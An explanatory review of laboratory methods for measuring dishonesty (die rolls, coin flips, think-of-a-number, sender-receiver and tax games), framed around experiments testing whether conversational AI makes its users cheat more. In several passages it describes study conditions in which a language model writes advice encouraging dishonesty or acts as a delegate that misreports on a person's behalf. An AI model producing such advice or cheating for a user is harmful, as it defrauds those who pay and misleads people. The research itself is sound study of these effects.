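# Measuring whether conversational AI makes people more dishonest in laboratory tasks

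## How experiments record cheating for small payoffs

Behavioural scientists often measure dishonesty with a private-report task, in which people are paid according to what they report about an outcome that only they have seen. Economists and psychologists have used such tasks since the 2000s to study when and how much people lie for money. Some researchers now use them to test whether conversational AI (systems such as chatbots that answer in ordinary language) changes how honest its users are. Whether the AI itself tells the truth is a separate subject.

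*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which participants roll a die in private and report the number. They are recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and earn £1.20 for about eight minutes. A reported 1 pays an extra £0.50, and each step up adds another £0.50, to a maximum of £3 for a 6. Before rolling, participants must answer three questions about these rules, and a second wrong answer to the same question ends their participation without pay. They are also told that the experimenters will pick one participant in ten at random and pay the die-roll money only to those picked. If a participant rolls a 2, the honest report is worth £1 and a false report of 6 is worth £3, so with a one-in-ten chance of payment, the lie gains her £0.20 on average.

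In a die-roll task, participants roll in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Since nobody can catch a lie, someone who rolls a 2 and reports it must have a reason other than fear of punishment to give up the money. Economists call that reason a lying cost, which may be guilt, self-image or a fear of looking dishonest. The researcher never learns who lied, but can compare the group's reports with the known odds of a fair die. Among 600 honest participants, about 100 would report each number, and the average report would be close to 3.5. If 200 of them report a 6, luck is not a plausible explanation, even though some of the 200 really did roll one. Estimating how many people lied from that surplus takes further assumptions.

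### What counts as a dishonest act

In these experiments, a dishonest act is a misreport, meaning that a person knowingly reports something other than what they saw, for gain and despite a clear instruction to report the truth. The definition is deliberately narrow because several other kinds of behaviour can earn the person the same payoff.

Taking as much as the rules allow is selfish but involves no lie, and many people seem willing to take money that they will not lie for. The economist Uri Gneezy showed this in 2005 with a two-person game, which Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) re-analyse in *Deception*. One player, the sender, knew what two options would pay each of them and told the other player, the receiver, which was better for the receiver. The receiver then chose without seeing the payoffs. In one version, the first option paid the sender $5 and the receiver $6, and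 the second reversed those amounts. In this version, 36% of senders lied by recommending the second option. Gneezy then let other people choose directly between the same two options, and 66% picked the one that favoured themselves. Because receivers had followed the message about 80% of the time, he carried out these direct choices with a probability of 80% to keep the comparison fair. When the selfish option gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $10, 17% lied to get it and 42% chose it directly. When it gained the sender $10 and cost the receiver $10, the figures were 52% and 91%.

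Breaking the rules without making a false statement is harder to distinguish from lying. Pascual-Ezama, Prelec and colleagues, in *Cheaters, Liars, or Both?*, asked people to flip a virtual coin once on their own phones and paid a $5 bonus for reporting "white". Participants could use any coin-flip website, but the one named in the instructions belonged to the researchers and logged every flip. In the laboratory group of 93, 10% got black, kept flipping until they got white, and then reported white. Another 13% flipped once, got black and reported white anyway, and 11% claimed white within five seconds without flipping at all. Among 85 online workers, the corresponding shares were 3.5%, 3.5% and 25%. The researchers call the people who kept flipping cheaters but not liars, since they broke the one-flip rule but did get white. That label depends on the wording of the task, because a person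 who is asked for the result of the first flip and reports the third has made a false statement. An ordinary private-report task has no hidden log, so it can't distinguish between these three groups.

People also misreport results by mistake because they forget a number, miscount or misunderstand the rules, which is why Leib and colleagues asked comprehension questions before the die roll. The risk is greatest when people mark their own work. In *The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 synthesis of 565 experiments, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig warn that an inflated score is not necessarily a lie, because people who score their own puzzles may sincerely believe a wrong solution is correct.

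### The main tasks

Most of the relevant evidence comes from six tasks. They differ in ways that affect how much people lie and how precisely researchers can measure the lying.

| Task | Who knows the truth | Who loses by a lie | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | Only the participant | The experimenter's budget | The number claimed; lying shows only across the group |
| Coin flip | Only the participant | The experimenter's budget | A win or a loss claimed; lying shows only across the group |
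| Think of a number | Only the participant, who keeps the number in mind | The experimenter's budget | "Yes, it matched" or "no"; lying shows only across the group |
| Self-scored puzzles | The participant, and in some versions the experimenter | The experimenter's budget | The score claimed, against a group that the experimenter marked or against the person's own sheet |
| Sender–receiver game | The sender and the experimenter | Another participant | Each sender's message, true or false |
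| Tax-reporting game | The participant, and usually the experimenter | Whoever would have received the tax | Income declared, against income earned |

In a coin-flip task, participants can lie for money only by reporting the winning side. In a die-roll task, they can lie fully, by claiming the highest payoff, or partially, by claiming more than the true amount but less than the maximum. Puzzles also allow partial lies. In the usual version, participants search grids of twelve numbers for the two that add up to exactly 10 until time runs out, then count their own successes and pay themselves. Few or none claim a perfect score, whereas in nearly every die-roll experiment some people claim the top number. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that this may be because a 6 is as likely as a 1, while a perfect score on a hard test is hard to believe.

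The think-of-a-number task gives participants the most protection from being caught. In *Incentives and cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) asked people to think of a number from 1 to 6, roll a die, and say whether the two matched. Only a "yes" earned the prize. Honest people would say yes one time in six. Even a hidden camera over the die could not expose a lie, because the chosen number exists only in the participant's head. Kajackaite and Gneezy designed the task because they suspected that some people in ordinary die-roll experiments stay honest because they worry that the experimenter can somehow see the die. People did lie more when seeing the die could not expose them.

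Sender–receiver games and die-roll tasks differ in how obvious they make the opportunity to lie. In a sender–receiver game, the false message is one of two permitted moves. The instructions of a die-roll task never mention lying, so participants have to notice the opportunity themselves. An adviser could therefore increase cheating in a die-roll task merely by pointing out the opportunity, without changing anyone's view of right and wrong. In sender–receiver games, some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver to do the opposite of what the message suggests, so the researcher records an honest message even though the sender meant to mislead.

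In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a tax-reporting game alongside a die-roll task because the game is closer to everyday experience. The moral setting also differs. Under-reporting income harms someone other than the experimenter, and it lets participants keep money they have already earned, whereas lying about a die roll gets them new money.

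### The first die-roll study

The die-roll task comes from *Lies in Disguise*, a 2008 working paper by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi that was published in a journal in 2013. The two economists ran the task with university students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007, adding it to the end of other researchers' sessions because it took less than ten minutes. A screen told each student that they would earn a small extra sum for filling in a questionnaire and that a die roll would determine the amount. A 1 paid one Swiss franc (about $0.80 at the time), a 2 paid two francs, and so on up to five francs for a 5, but a 6 paid nothing.

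The experimenters stayed out of the room, and every screen reminded the students that only the first throw counted. The students had to throw at least twice, officially to check that the die worked, but the extra throws also made lying easier. After the second throw, the die no longer showed the number that counted, and students could report the result of a later throw instead of inventing one.

Of the students who took part in this basic version, 389 had never met the task before. An honest group would have claimed each payoff about 16.7% of the time. They claimed the following:

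| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Students claimed about 3.5 francs on average, whereas honest reports would have averaged 2.5. Many students therefore lied, but 25 claimed nothing when they could have claimed five francs. These results are inconsistent with both the theory that everyone maximises income and the theory that everyone is honest.

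Surprisingly, more than one in four of the students' reports were 4s, when honest reporting would produce about one in six. Some students must have rolled a lower-paying number and lied, but claimed one franc less than the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi show that a simple distaste for lying cannot explain this. If the discomfort grows with the amount gained by lying, a person might be willing to add up to three francs but no more. That person would claim 3 francs after a roll worth 0, but 5 francs after a roll worth 3. Such people would leave the middle payoffs as often as they moved into them, so no payoff below the maximum should make up more than one sixth of reports.

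Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's preferred explanation for partial lies is that people want to disguise their dishonesty, partly from themselves. Reporting a 4 looks more innocent than reporting a 5. When the researchers paid newcomers to guess what others had reported, 25 of 41 did not expect 4s to be unusually common, so a 4 could pass as honest to them. Some people also seem reluctant to be greedy. In a version without a die, where students simply named a payoff from zero to five francs and had no need to lie, five of 34 asked for less than the full amount. That group was small, and the researchers do not claim to have isolated a single motive. They report partial lies in every variant of the die-roll task they tried, including one with tripled payoffs and one with stricter anonymity.

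### Random assignment and the baseline

Because the odds of a die are known, researchers can show that some people lied by testing a single group, but to show that a chatbot made them lie, they need at least two randomly assigned groups, called arms. People in one arm have some contact with an AI before or while they report, and people in the baseline arm report without contact with an AI or any other adviser. Random assignment spreads scruples, money worries and familiarity with the task across the arms, so a difference too large for chance must come from the contact.

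The baseline has to run at the same time as the AI arm and with the same kind of people. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi did this for their main variants by splitting each session between the variant and the basic task. In one set of their sessions, 27.5% of the 80 baseline students claimed five francs. In another set, with the same instructions in the same laboratory, 42.2% of 128 did. Chance explains some of that gap because the groups were small, but anyone who compared a new AI arm with an old published figure could find a difference of about 15 percentage points that had nothing to do with AI. Experience also shifts the results. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%.

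Leib and colleagues assigned 1,817 people to nine arms. People in eight of them read a short piece of advice before reporting, and the ninth was the baseline. The advice encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, it was written by either a language model or a human, and readers either knew or did not know which. Comparing these arms with the baseline shows the effect of the advice, and comparing the AI and human arms shows whether it mattered that a machine wrote it. In Köbis and colleagues' first experiment, participants in the control arm reported ten die rolls themselves, at one to six US cents a roll, while everyone else had a machine do the reporting.

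In 2021, Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, three of the researchers behind the delegation study, described four roles in which an AI can affect a person's honesty. It can be a role model whose conduct people copy, an adviser that recommends a course of action, a partner that cheats together with a person for a shared gain, or a delegate that cheats on a person's behalf while that person chooses not to notice. They suspected that the partner and the delegate were more dangerous, because both let people profit from a lie and still feel honest. Few experiments existed, so they called for direct tests of whether an AI in each role leads people to cheat more than a human in the same role would.

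## Estimating dishonesty when no single lie can be seen

Several methods estimate how much a group lied by comparing its reports with the known odds, and they can give very different answers for the same reports.

### Three estimates from one set of reports

The standardised report compares a group's average with the honest average, which is 3.5 for a six-sided die. For example, a group that averages 4.0 has over-reported by 0.5. The most it could have over-reported is 2.5, if everyone had claimed a 6. Dividing 0.5 by 2.5 gives a standardised report of 0.2. In general:

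standardised report = (mean report − 3.5) / (6 − 3.5)

The result is about 0 if everyone is honest and exactly 1 if everyone claims the maximum. For other tasks, researchers replace 3.5 and 6 with the honest average and the highest possible report, which puts different tasks on one scale.

Researchers can also count the 6s. Suppose that a share f of the group always claims a 6 and that everyone else claims one only after rolling it. The share of 6s among the reports, s, is then f + (1 − f)/6. Solving for f gives the estimated share of full liars:

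f = (s − 1/6) / (5/6)

If a third of the reports are 6s, the estimate is 20%.

When every lie is a full lie, the estimated share of full liars matches the standardised report. Full liars average 6 and everyone else averages 3.5, so a group with 20% full liars averages 4.0 and has a standardised report of 0.2. Partial lies make the two measures differ. If everyone who rolls below 5 reports a 5, only one report in six is a 6, so the estimated share of full liars is zero, but the average report is about 5.17 and the standardised report is 0.67. The gap is smaller in *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions*, an experiment in which 48 people reported repeated rolls. They claimed a 6 on 20.8% of rolls, which implies only about 5% full lies, but they also claimed many 4s and 5s, and their average of 3.98 gives a standardised report of 0.19.

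Researchers can estimate the share of people who are fully honest from the share who report the lowest payoff. Nobody gains by reporting it falsely, so researchers assume that everyone who reports it really rolled it. Since honest people get the lowest payoff one time in six, the honest share is about six times the share of lowest-payoff reports. This estimate also assumes that someone who is honest after the worst roll, when lying pays most, would be honest after any other roll.

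Some direct evidence suggests that people rarely lie downward. *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution* (Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval, 2018) cites two experiments in which the researchers could see the true outcomes. In one, no participant claimed less than they had got. In the other, which used a die that secretly transmitted its result, nine of 2,880 reports were too low. Even rare cases matter, though, because the formula multiplies them by six. If 1% of a group falsely claimed the lowest payoff, the estimated honest share would be six percentage points too high.

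The table applies all three formulas to the 389 newcomers in Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's Zurich study. The expected average from honest reports was 2.5 francs, and the maximum was 5. The ranges allow for chance but not for mistaken assumptions.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised report | (3.52 − 2.5) / 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| Full liars | (0.350 − 0.167) / 0.833 | 22% | 16% to 28% |
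| Fully honest people | 6 × 25/389 | 39% | 24% to 53% |

The honest share is the least precise estimate because it depends on the 25 students who claimed nothing. In the abstract of an early version, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call 22% the maximum share of full liars. A student who rolled a 4 and claimed five francs counts as a full liar here, even if the same student would have told a smaller lie after a worse roll. They classify about another 20% as partial liars, leaving about a fifth of the students in none of the three groups. They also advise caution with the absolute numbers because honesty depends on the situation.

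### Formal estimators

For tasks with a yes-or-no answer, the psychologists Morten Moshagen and Benjamin Hilbig proposed a model in 2017, which Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, explain and extend. In this model, a person is prepared to lie with probability d and then says yes whatever happens. Otherwise, the person says yes only after really winning, which happens with probability p:

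P(yes) = d + (1 − d) × p

For a single group, solving this for d gives the full-liar formula again. The model is more useful for comparing people or arms. Ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no data, relates a treatment to the chance of saying yes. Because many of those who say yes are honest winners, this understates how much the treatment changes lying. If lying on a coin flip rises from 20% to 30%, the odds of lying grow by a factor of 1.71, but reported wins rise only from 60% to 65%, and their odds grow by a factor of 1.24. Moshagen and Hilbig's version of the regression removes this bias by relating the treatment to d instead.

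Heck and colleagues extended the method to cover studies with different odds of winning and applied it to 5,002 responses from 16 studies. They estimated that 26% of people were prepared to lie, with a 95% interval from 19% to 34%. When they ignored the differences between studies, the estimate was 23% with an interval from 21% to 25%, which made the result look more precise than it was.

The simple formulas assume that exactly the expected share of people won, but a small group can have more or fewer wins than expected. For example, if two of four people report heads, the simple formula implies that nobody lied, even though there is a 25% chance that only one of the four got heads and a 6% chance that none did. Garbarino and colleagues account for this by considering every possible number of true wins, T, up to the number of reported wins, R, in a group of N people. For each T, they calculate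 the share of losers who lied, (R − T)/(N − T). They then average these shares, giving more weight to values of T that are more likely under fair odds. When 60 of 100 people report heads, the simple formula gives a lying rate of 20%, and their method gives 19.6% with a 95% interval from 4% to 34%.

Hugh-Jones (2019) showed with simulations in *True lies* that those intervals are too narrow. The supposed 95% intervals contained the true lying rate only 71% of the time. One reason is that the method's weights take too little account of what the reports reveal about luck. If ten people out of ten report heads, the method puts the chance that all ten really got heads at 1 in 1,024. It estimates that 100% of the losers lied, with an interval from 100% to 100%. But if two of the ten would lie if they lost and the other eight are honest, the eight must have got heads, so the chance that all ten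 did is one in four. Another problem is that the method estimates how many of the people who happened to lose told a lie, while researchers usually want to know how many people in the whole group would lie if they lost.

Hugh-Jones recommends standard binomial intervals for groups of at least 100 and Bayesian intervals for smaller ones. The Bayesian method starts with a range of possible lying rates and uses the reports to update how likely each rate is. In one die-roll experiment, 57 of 98 people claimed the best outcome, which implies a lying rate of about 50%. Garbarino and colleagues' method gave an interval from 45% to 54%, while the Bayesian interval was much wider, from 38% to 61%.

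Garbarino and colleagues also compare groups by checking whether their intervals overlap. For an experiment with bankers, they estimate lying at 6% in the control group and 26% among bankers reminded of their professional identity. They say the significance test fails because the intervals overlap, but two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. A direct test of the difference avoids this problem, and the researchers who ran the experiment did find a significant difference in reported success.

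### What privacy costs in sample size

Suppose that contact with a chatbot raises lying from 20% to 30% among people who see the losing side of a coin. Half of each group wins honestly. In the baseline group, 20% of the other half lie, so 60% of people report a win (50% + 10%). In the chatbot group, 65% do (50% + 15%), so a ten-point rise in lying raises reported wins by five points.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each arm is:

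n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

a and b are the two shares the researcher compares. The factor 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², which corresponds to a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (the test's power).

- **If the flips are private:** 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 people per arm.
- **If the researcher can see each lie:** 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290 people per arm.

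Privacy raises the number of recruits needed per arm from about 580 to 1,470, or about two and a half times as many. The 580 is double the 290 given above because the 290 includes only people who saw the losing side, and a fair coin shows that side to about half of recruits. Comparing 1,470 directly with 290 would make the increase look fivefold.

A task with fewer honest winners requires fewer participants. If people roll a die and only a 6 pays, the same rise in lying moves reported wins from 33.3% to 41.7%, which takes about 530 people per arm to detect. This assumes that people lie just as often when the odds of winning are lower. Heck and colleagues' data were ambiguous on that point, and they cite a larger review that found more lying when honest wins were more likely.

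Testing whether a single group lied at all takes fewer people than comparing two groups, because researchers compare the group's reports with known odds instead of with a second set of reports that also varies by chance. Even so, Hugh-Jones calculates that a coin-flip experiment with 100 people has an 81% chance of detecting lying if the true rate of lying is 25%, but only a 21% chance if it is 10%.

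Researchers can keep samples small by planning only for large effects. *General Belief in a Just World Is Positively Associated with Dishonest Behavior*, a coin-toss study, needed at least 300 participants after allowing for the noise from the coin, and the researchers recruited 501. They assumed that 20% of people were dishonest, and the sample was planned to detect an odds ratio of 2.5, which would raise the lying rate from 20% to about 38%. The AI-advice experiment by Leib and colleagues had about 200 people in each arm. Two die-roll arms of that size have 80% power only for a difference of about 0.2 in the standardised report, though the researchers could detect smaller effects by pooling several arms.

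### What repeated rolls add

Asking each person to flip the coin several times averages out much of the luck. Suppose some people always claim a win and everyone else is always honest. With ten flips each, the variance of a person's share of reported wins falls from 0.24 to 0.06 in the baseline and from 0.2275 to 0.07 in the chatbot arm. The experiment then needs 7.85 × (0.06 + 0.07) / 0.05² ≈ 410 people per arm, compared with 1,470 for a single flip. Each further flip helps less, and even with unlimited flips the experiment would need about 290 people per arm, because people differ in whether they lie.

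Repeated flips also allow a rough estimate for each person. Harmon (2021), in *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games*, defines a person's cheat rate as the probability of claiming a win after a loss. The estimate is (share of reported wins − p) / (1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, so someone who reports eight wins in ten coin flips has an estimated cheat rate of 60%. That person may have been lucky, since about 5.5% of honest people get eight or more wins. Someone who cheats half the time in general may also cheat more or less than that in any ten flips.

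These errors make individual scores unreliable, but they do not bias a comparison between randomly assigned arms, where cheating is the outcome. They do bias results when researchers use cheating to predict something else, such as misconduct at work, because the noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Harmon addresses this by calculating two cheat rates for each person from separate sets of rounds. Luck in one set is unrelated to luck in the other, so any correlation between the two rates reflects real differences between people. This works only if a person's behaviour is reasonably stable. People may learn or tire as the rounds go on, so Harmon suggests leaving out some early or late rounds as a check.

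Asking each participant to report several coin flips weakens the privacy that makes these tasks work. An honest person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten flips out of ten, so if 50 people in a group of 1,000 report ten wins, nearly all of those 50 lied. Participants who realise this may cheat less, or claim seven or eight wins to avoid suspicion, so a ten-flip task may not measure quite the same behaviour as a single flip.

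Even an unlimited number of die rolls can't always show how often someone lies. Harmon compares two people. One adds 1 to every roll below 6, and the other reports a 6 after rolling a 1 but is otherwise honest. In the long run, both report 2, 3, 4 and 5 one sixth of the time each and 6 one third of the time, even though the first person lies five times as often. Harmon therefore recommends yes-or-no tasks for studying whether people lie, because die reports don't separate how often people lie from how large their lies are.

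### What a null result must show

When an experiment finds no significant difference between a chatbot arm and a baseline, the chatbot may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. With 200 people per arm and one coin flip each, a researcher would miss a rise in lying from 20% to 30% about 82% of the time. Hugh-Jones re-analysed an experiment on lying to people of the same or another caste and found that, for one group, the data were compatible with a difference of up to 40 percentage points in either direction.

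To show that an effect is absent or negligible, researchers need to choose the smallest effect that would matter, ideally before they see the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the results rule out effects of that size or larger in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen limits. This can take even more people than detecting an effect. If 20% of people lie in both arms, showing that the lying rates differ by less than ten points takes about 1,640 people per arm with one coin flip each, again with 80% power.

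In a comparison from Leib and colleagues, people who read no advice reported die rolls that averaged 0.017 higher than those of people who read advice to be honest (standard error 0.115). The 90% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.21, or from −0.07 to 0.08 in standardised units. These data count as evidence that the two groups are equivalent if the smallest effect of interest is 0.10 standardised units, but they are inconclusive if it is 0.05. The baseline had a standardised report of only 0.19, so the data are also compatible with advice to be honest having removed about two fifths of the dishonesty.

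Researchers can also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit an effect of some plausible size. Heck and colleagues treat a factor above three as moderate evidence. In their data, the factor in favour of no difference between men and women was 8.1, while the factor against any link with extraversion was 2.8, which is ambiguous. Their simulations suggest that a study of small personality effects needs at least 3,200 participants to have a 72% chance of finding moderate evidence either way.

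The size of a Bayes factor depends heavily on which models researchers compare. Leib and colleagues found that their data were over two million times more likely under a model with only the type of advice than under one that added the advice's author, whether readers knew who the author was, and every interaction. Against the closest of the simpler alternatives they tested, the factor was only about ten. The larger figure is evidence against adding all those terms at once, so it provides little evidence about any one of them.

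A null result also means little if the measure had little room to change. In one of the data sets that Heck and colleagues re-analysed, 650 people had a 25% chance of winning honestly, and 26.3% claimed a win. The estimated lying rate is (0.263 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 2%. Even an AI system that was very good at making people more honest could hardly have lowered that rate, a problem researchers call a floor effect.

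A nearly honest baseline leaves room for lying to increase, but a null result is still hard to interpret. The payoff may have been too small to tempt anyone, or participants may not have noticed that they could lie. Researchers can check this by adding an arm with a treatment that has increased cheating in earlier studies. If that arm shows no increase either, the task probably explains the null result.

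*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* found very small and mostly non-significant differences between conditions, even though there was some cheating to reduce and plenty of room for more. Honest participants would have given up half of the maximum payoff on average. Participants actually gave up 42% of it in a task with ten coin flips and 31% in a die-roll task, which correspond to standardised reports of 0.16 and 0.38.

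## How payoff size and anonymity change cheating

Researchers who have raised the payoffs in die-roll and coin-flip tasks have mostly seen little change in lying, although larger payoffs should bring more lies if people weigh the money they could gain against their discomfort with lying.

### What happens when lying pays more

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies of 44,390 people in 47 countries, using die rolls, coin flips and similar private-report tasks. The average standardised report was 0.234, meaning participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. That average is less certain than the number of participants suggests, because people in the same study tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, Abeler and his colleagues could confidently rule out only averages of 0.38 or more.

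The difference in pay between the best-paid and worst-paid report ranged from a few cents to $50. Each extra dollar was associated with a standardised report that was 0.005 lower across studies, but 0.003 higher between arms of the same study. The within-study comparison is more trustworthy, since studies with high payoffs may also differ in their participants or instructions. By that estimate, an extra $10 raises the average reported die roll by less than 0.1. Both estimates assume that each extra dollar has the same effect across the whole range, so they could miss a change at the low end, such as between five cents and one dollar.

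Gerlach and colleagues analysed about 44,000 choices from 130 articles, covering four kinds of task. The average standardised report was 0.30 in die-roll tasks, 0.31 in coin flips and 0.17 in puzzles, while 51% of senders lied in sender–receiver games. They estimate that up to 52% of people in die-roll tasks lied. In the 33 studies where experimenters randomly assigned people to higher or lower payoffs, higher payoffs increased lying in sender–receiver games but not in the other three tasks. Neither the absolute nor the relative increase in payoff explained how much lying changed, so something else about sender–receiver games probably makes people more responsive to money.

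The two reviews share many studies, so they are not independent. Gerlach and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured significant results, and two standard corrections for this lowered their average for die-roll tasks. The research-methods blog Data Colada rejects such averages altogether, arguing that even studies with a simple private coin flip differ too much to combine. That objection is weaker against the 33 payoff comparisons, because each compares randomly assigned people within a single study.

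Payoff size may matter more when people cheat together. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis with 10,923 participants, reports more joint cheating when financial incentives are high.

### The lying cost and the wish to appear honest

In the simplest model, a person lies if the gain exceeds their lying cost:

m′ − m > C

Here m is the payoff for telling the truth, m′ is the payoff for the lie, and C is the lying cost, measured in money. Someone with a lying cost of zero lies for any gain, someone with an infinite cost never lies, and everyone else lies when the gain, m′ − m, exceeds C. The share of people who lie for a given gain is therefore the share whose lying cost is below it. If lying doesn't increase between $1 and $50, either very few people have a lying cost in that range or the cost rises along with the payoff.

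A larger payoff could make people more reluctant to lie because they feel guiltier about taking more. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe a puzzle experiment from 2008 in which people cheated a little when each puzzle paid 10 or 50 cents and not at all when it paid $2.50 or $5. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tripled their top payoff from 5 to 15 francs, the share of liars did not change significantly. They concluded that either greater reluctance to lie had offset the larger gain, or the stakes did not affect lying.

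Kajackaite and Gneezy propose instead that the fear of exposure grows with the payoff. In their model, a person lies if:

m′ − m − C − γ × f(m′, m, p) > 0

The function f measures fear. It rises with p, the person's perceived chance of exposure, and rises faster and faster as the gain grows. The factor γ is how strongly a particular person feels this fear.

For example, suppose a woman has a lying cost of $2 and her fear of exposure costs her 0.02 times the square of the gain. She won't lie for $1, because that doesn't cover her lying cost. She will lie for $5 or $20. At $50 she is honest again, because the fear alone costs her $50. If she were certain nobody could expose her, she would lie for $50 too. Raising the payoff can therefore lead some people to start lying and others to stop, leaving the total amount of lying about the same.

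People may also dislike looking like a liar even when they expect no punishment. Abeler and colleagues put this into a model for a die that pays from 1 to 6. A person who reports r gets a utility of:

r − c − θ × Λ(r)

The fixed lying cost c applies only if the report is false. Λ(r) is the share of liars among everyone who reports r, and θ is how much the person minds being taken for one of them. Abeler and colleagues set c to 3 and spread θ evenly between 0 and 12. In equilibrium, when people's beliefs about how many others are lying are correct, liars make up 37% of the people who report a 6, 15% of those who report a 5, and none of those who report a lower number.

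A person who rolls a 1 gets a utility of 1 by being honest, 3 − 0.37θ by claiming a 6, and 2 − 0.15θ by claiming a 5. If θ is below about 4.5, the person claims a 6. If θ is between about 4.5 and 6.7, the person claims a 5, which looks less suspicious. If θ is higher, the person is honest. The model can therefore explain partial lies. It predicts that 27% of reports will be 6s and 7% will be 1s, close to the average across experiments.

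The calibration doesn't specify how the two costs change with the payoff. If c and θ stayed the same while every payoff rose tenfold, nearly everyone would claim a 6. The pooled data rule that out, so at least one of the costs must grow with the payoff.

Abeler and colleagues tested the wish to appear honest by changing how believable a lie was. Students drew one of 50 chips from an envelope in private and received the amount they reported, either £4 or £10. In one arm, five of the chips were worth £10, and in the other, 30 were. In both arms, students who drew £4 could gain £6 by lying. An estimated 39% of them lied when there were five £10 chips, and 67% lied when there were 30. These rates would have been equal if only the gain and a private dislike of lying mattered.

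Other motives could explain the result. For instance, some students may have claimed £10 because they didn't want to earn less than everyone else. To check this, Abeler and colleagues led one group of students to expect that 41% of people would claim £10 and another group to expect 62%. In the first group, 55% claimed £10, compared with 49% in the second. The difference was not significant, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 15 percentage points or more. Only two models fit the results of all their tests, and both combined a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest.

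### Three kinds of anonymity

Researchers may call a task anonymous because nobody else sees the true outcome, because nobody can link a report to a name, or because nobody else learns what the person reported. A task can offer some of these protections without the others.

| Task | Can others see the true outcome? | Can others link the report to a person? | Do others learn the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
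| Ordinary laboratory die roll | No | Usually, when they pay the person | Yes |
| Think of a number | No, even with a hidden camera | Usually, when they pay the person | Yes |
| Computer draw, with students taking their own pay | Yes | No | Yes, by counting the money left |
| Die roll on an online panel | No, unless a website records the roll | Yes, to an account | Yes |

Researchers need participants' reports as data, so they can't fully hide what people claimed. But they can let participants type their reports instead of giving them face to face.

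Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi still found partial lies in a version of their task with stricter anonymity. If people told partial lies only to look honest to the experimenter, such lies should have become rare once it was harder to tell who had reported what. Some people may have told them to look honest to themselves, or because they didn't trust the added anonymity.

Abeler and colleagues came closer to separating the first two kinds of anonymity. In one arm, 155 students privately drew a chip numbered from 1 to 10, wrote down the number and collected that many pounds from the experimenter. In the other, 133 students made the draw on a computer, so the experimenter could later see the result. To keep their names from being linked to the results, these students chose their own seats, took their pay from an envelope of ten £1 coins and left without signing anything or meeting the experimenter.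 Afterwards, the experimenter counted the coins left at each desk and compared the number with the draw on that computer.

The students who used the computer claimed considerably less, even though nobody could connect a lie with a name. This arm had less privacy about the outcome but more about identity. Privacy about identity should encourage lying if it has any effect, so a visible outcome probably discourages lying more than this comparison suggests. Another 69 students used the computer without the special payment procedure. Fewer of them lied, but the difference was not significant in a group that small.

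Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, also compared tasks in which the experimenter could check the outcome with tasks in which the experimenter could not. More people told partial lies when the experimenter could not check. The wish to appear honest explains this well, because a person who secretly draws a 2 may look more honest by claiming an 8 than a 10. If the experimenter can see the 2, both claims are obvious lies.

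That explanation is incomplete. Abeler and colleagues' calibrated model predicts that every liar will claim the maximum when the outcome is visible, but only about 60% of the liars in their experiment did. The rest may have felt worse about larger lies or not wanted to seem greedy.

### When nobody can expose a lie

Kajackaite and Gneezy varied the payoff and the risk of exposure in the same experiment. Students in San Diego could win a prize by reporting a 5 in an ordinary die-roll task or a match in the think-of-a-number task. The prize was $1, $5, $20 or $50, and 75 students took part in each of the eight combinations of task and prize.

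People lied more in the think-of-a-number task than in the ordinary die-roll task at every prize level, and larger prizes increased lying only in the think-of-a-number task. Kajackaite and Gneezy conclude that many people weigh the gain against their reluctance to lie, but that fear of exposure hides this in the ordinary task.

The lack of an effect in the ordinary task is weaker evidence than the increase in the other task, because a modest effect of money could easily have gone undetected. With 75 people per group, a comparison between two prizes has 80% power only if reported wins differ by about 22 percentage points, which corresponds to a difference of about 26 points in the lying rate.

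The difference between the tasks may also come partly from self-deception. In the think-of-a-number task, people can half-persuade themselves that they had the winning number in mind all along, which may make lying less uncomfortable. This is harder to do after seeing a 2 on a die.

Fear of exposure could also explain why money matters in sender–receiver games, where senders have little reason to fear a penalty because the rules allow false messages. Kajackaite and Gneezy point to a 2013 experiment in which people played chief executives reporting their company's earnings. The experimenters told them that a false report was legal. A false report always paid 1.5 francs, while the payoff for the truth varied from 0.3 to 1.5 francs. Lying rose from 18% to as much as 79% as it became more profitable. The business setting may have contributed to this, and so may each person's ability to compare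 several payoffs.

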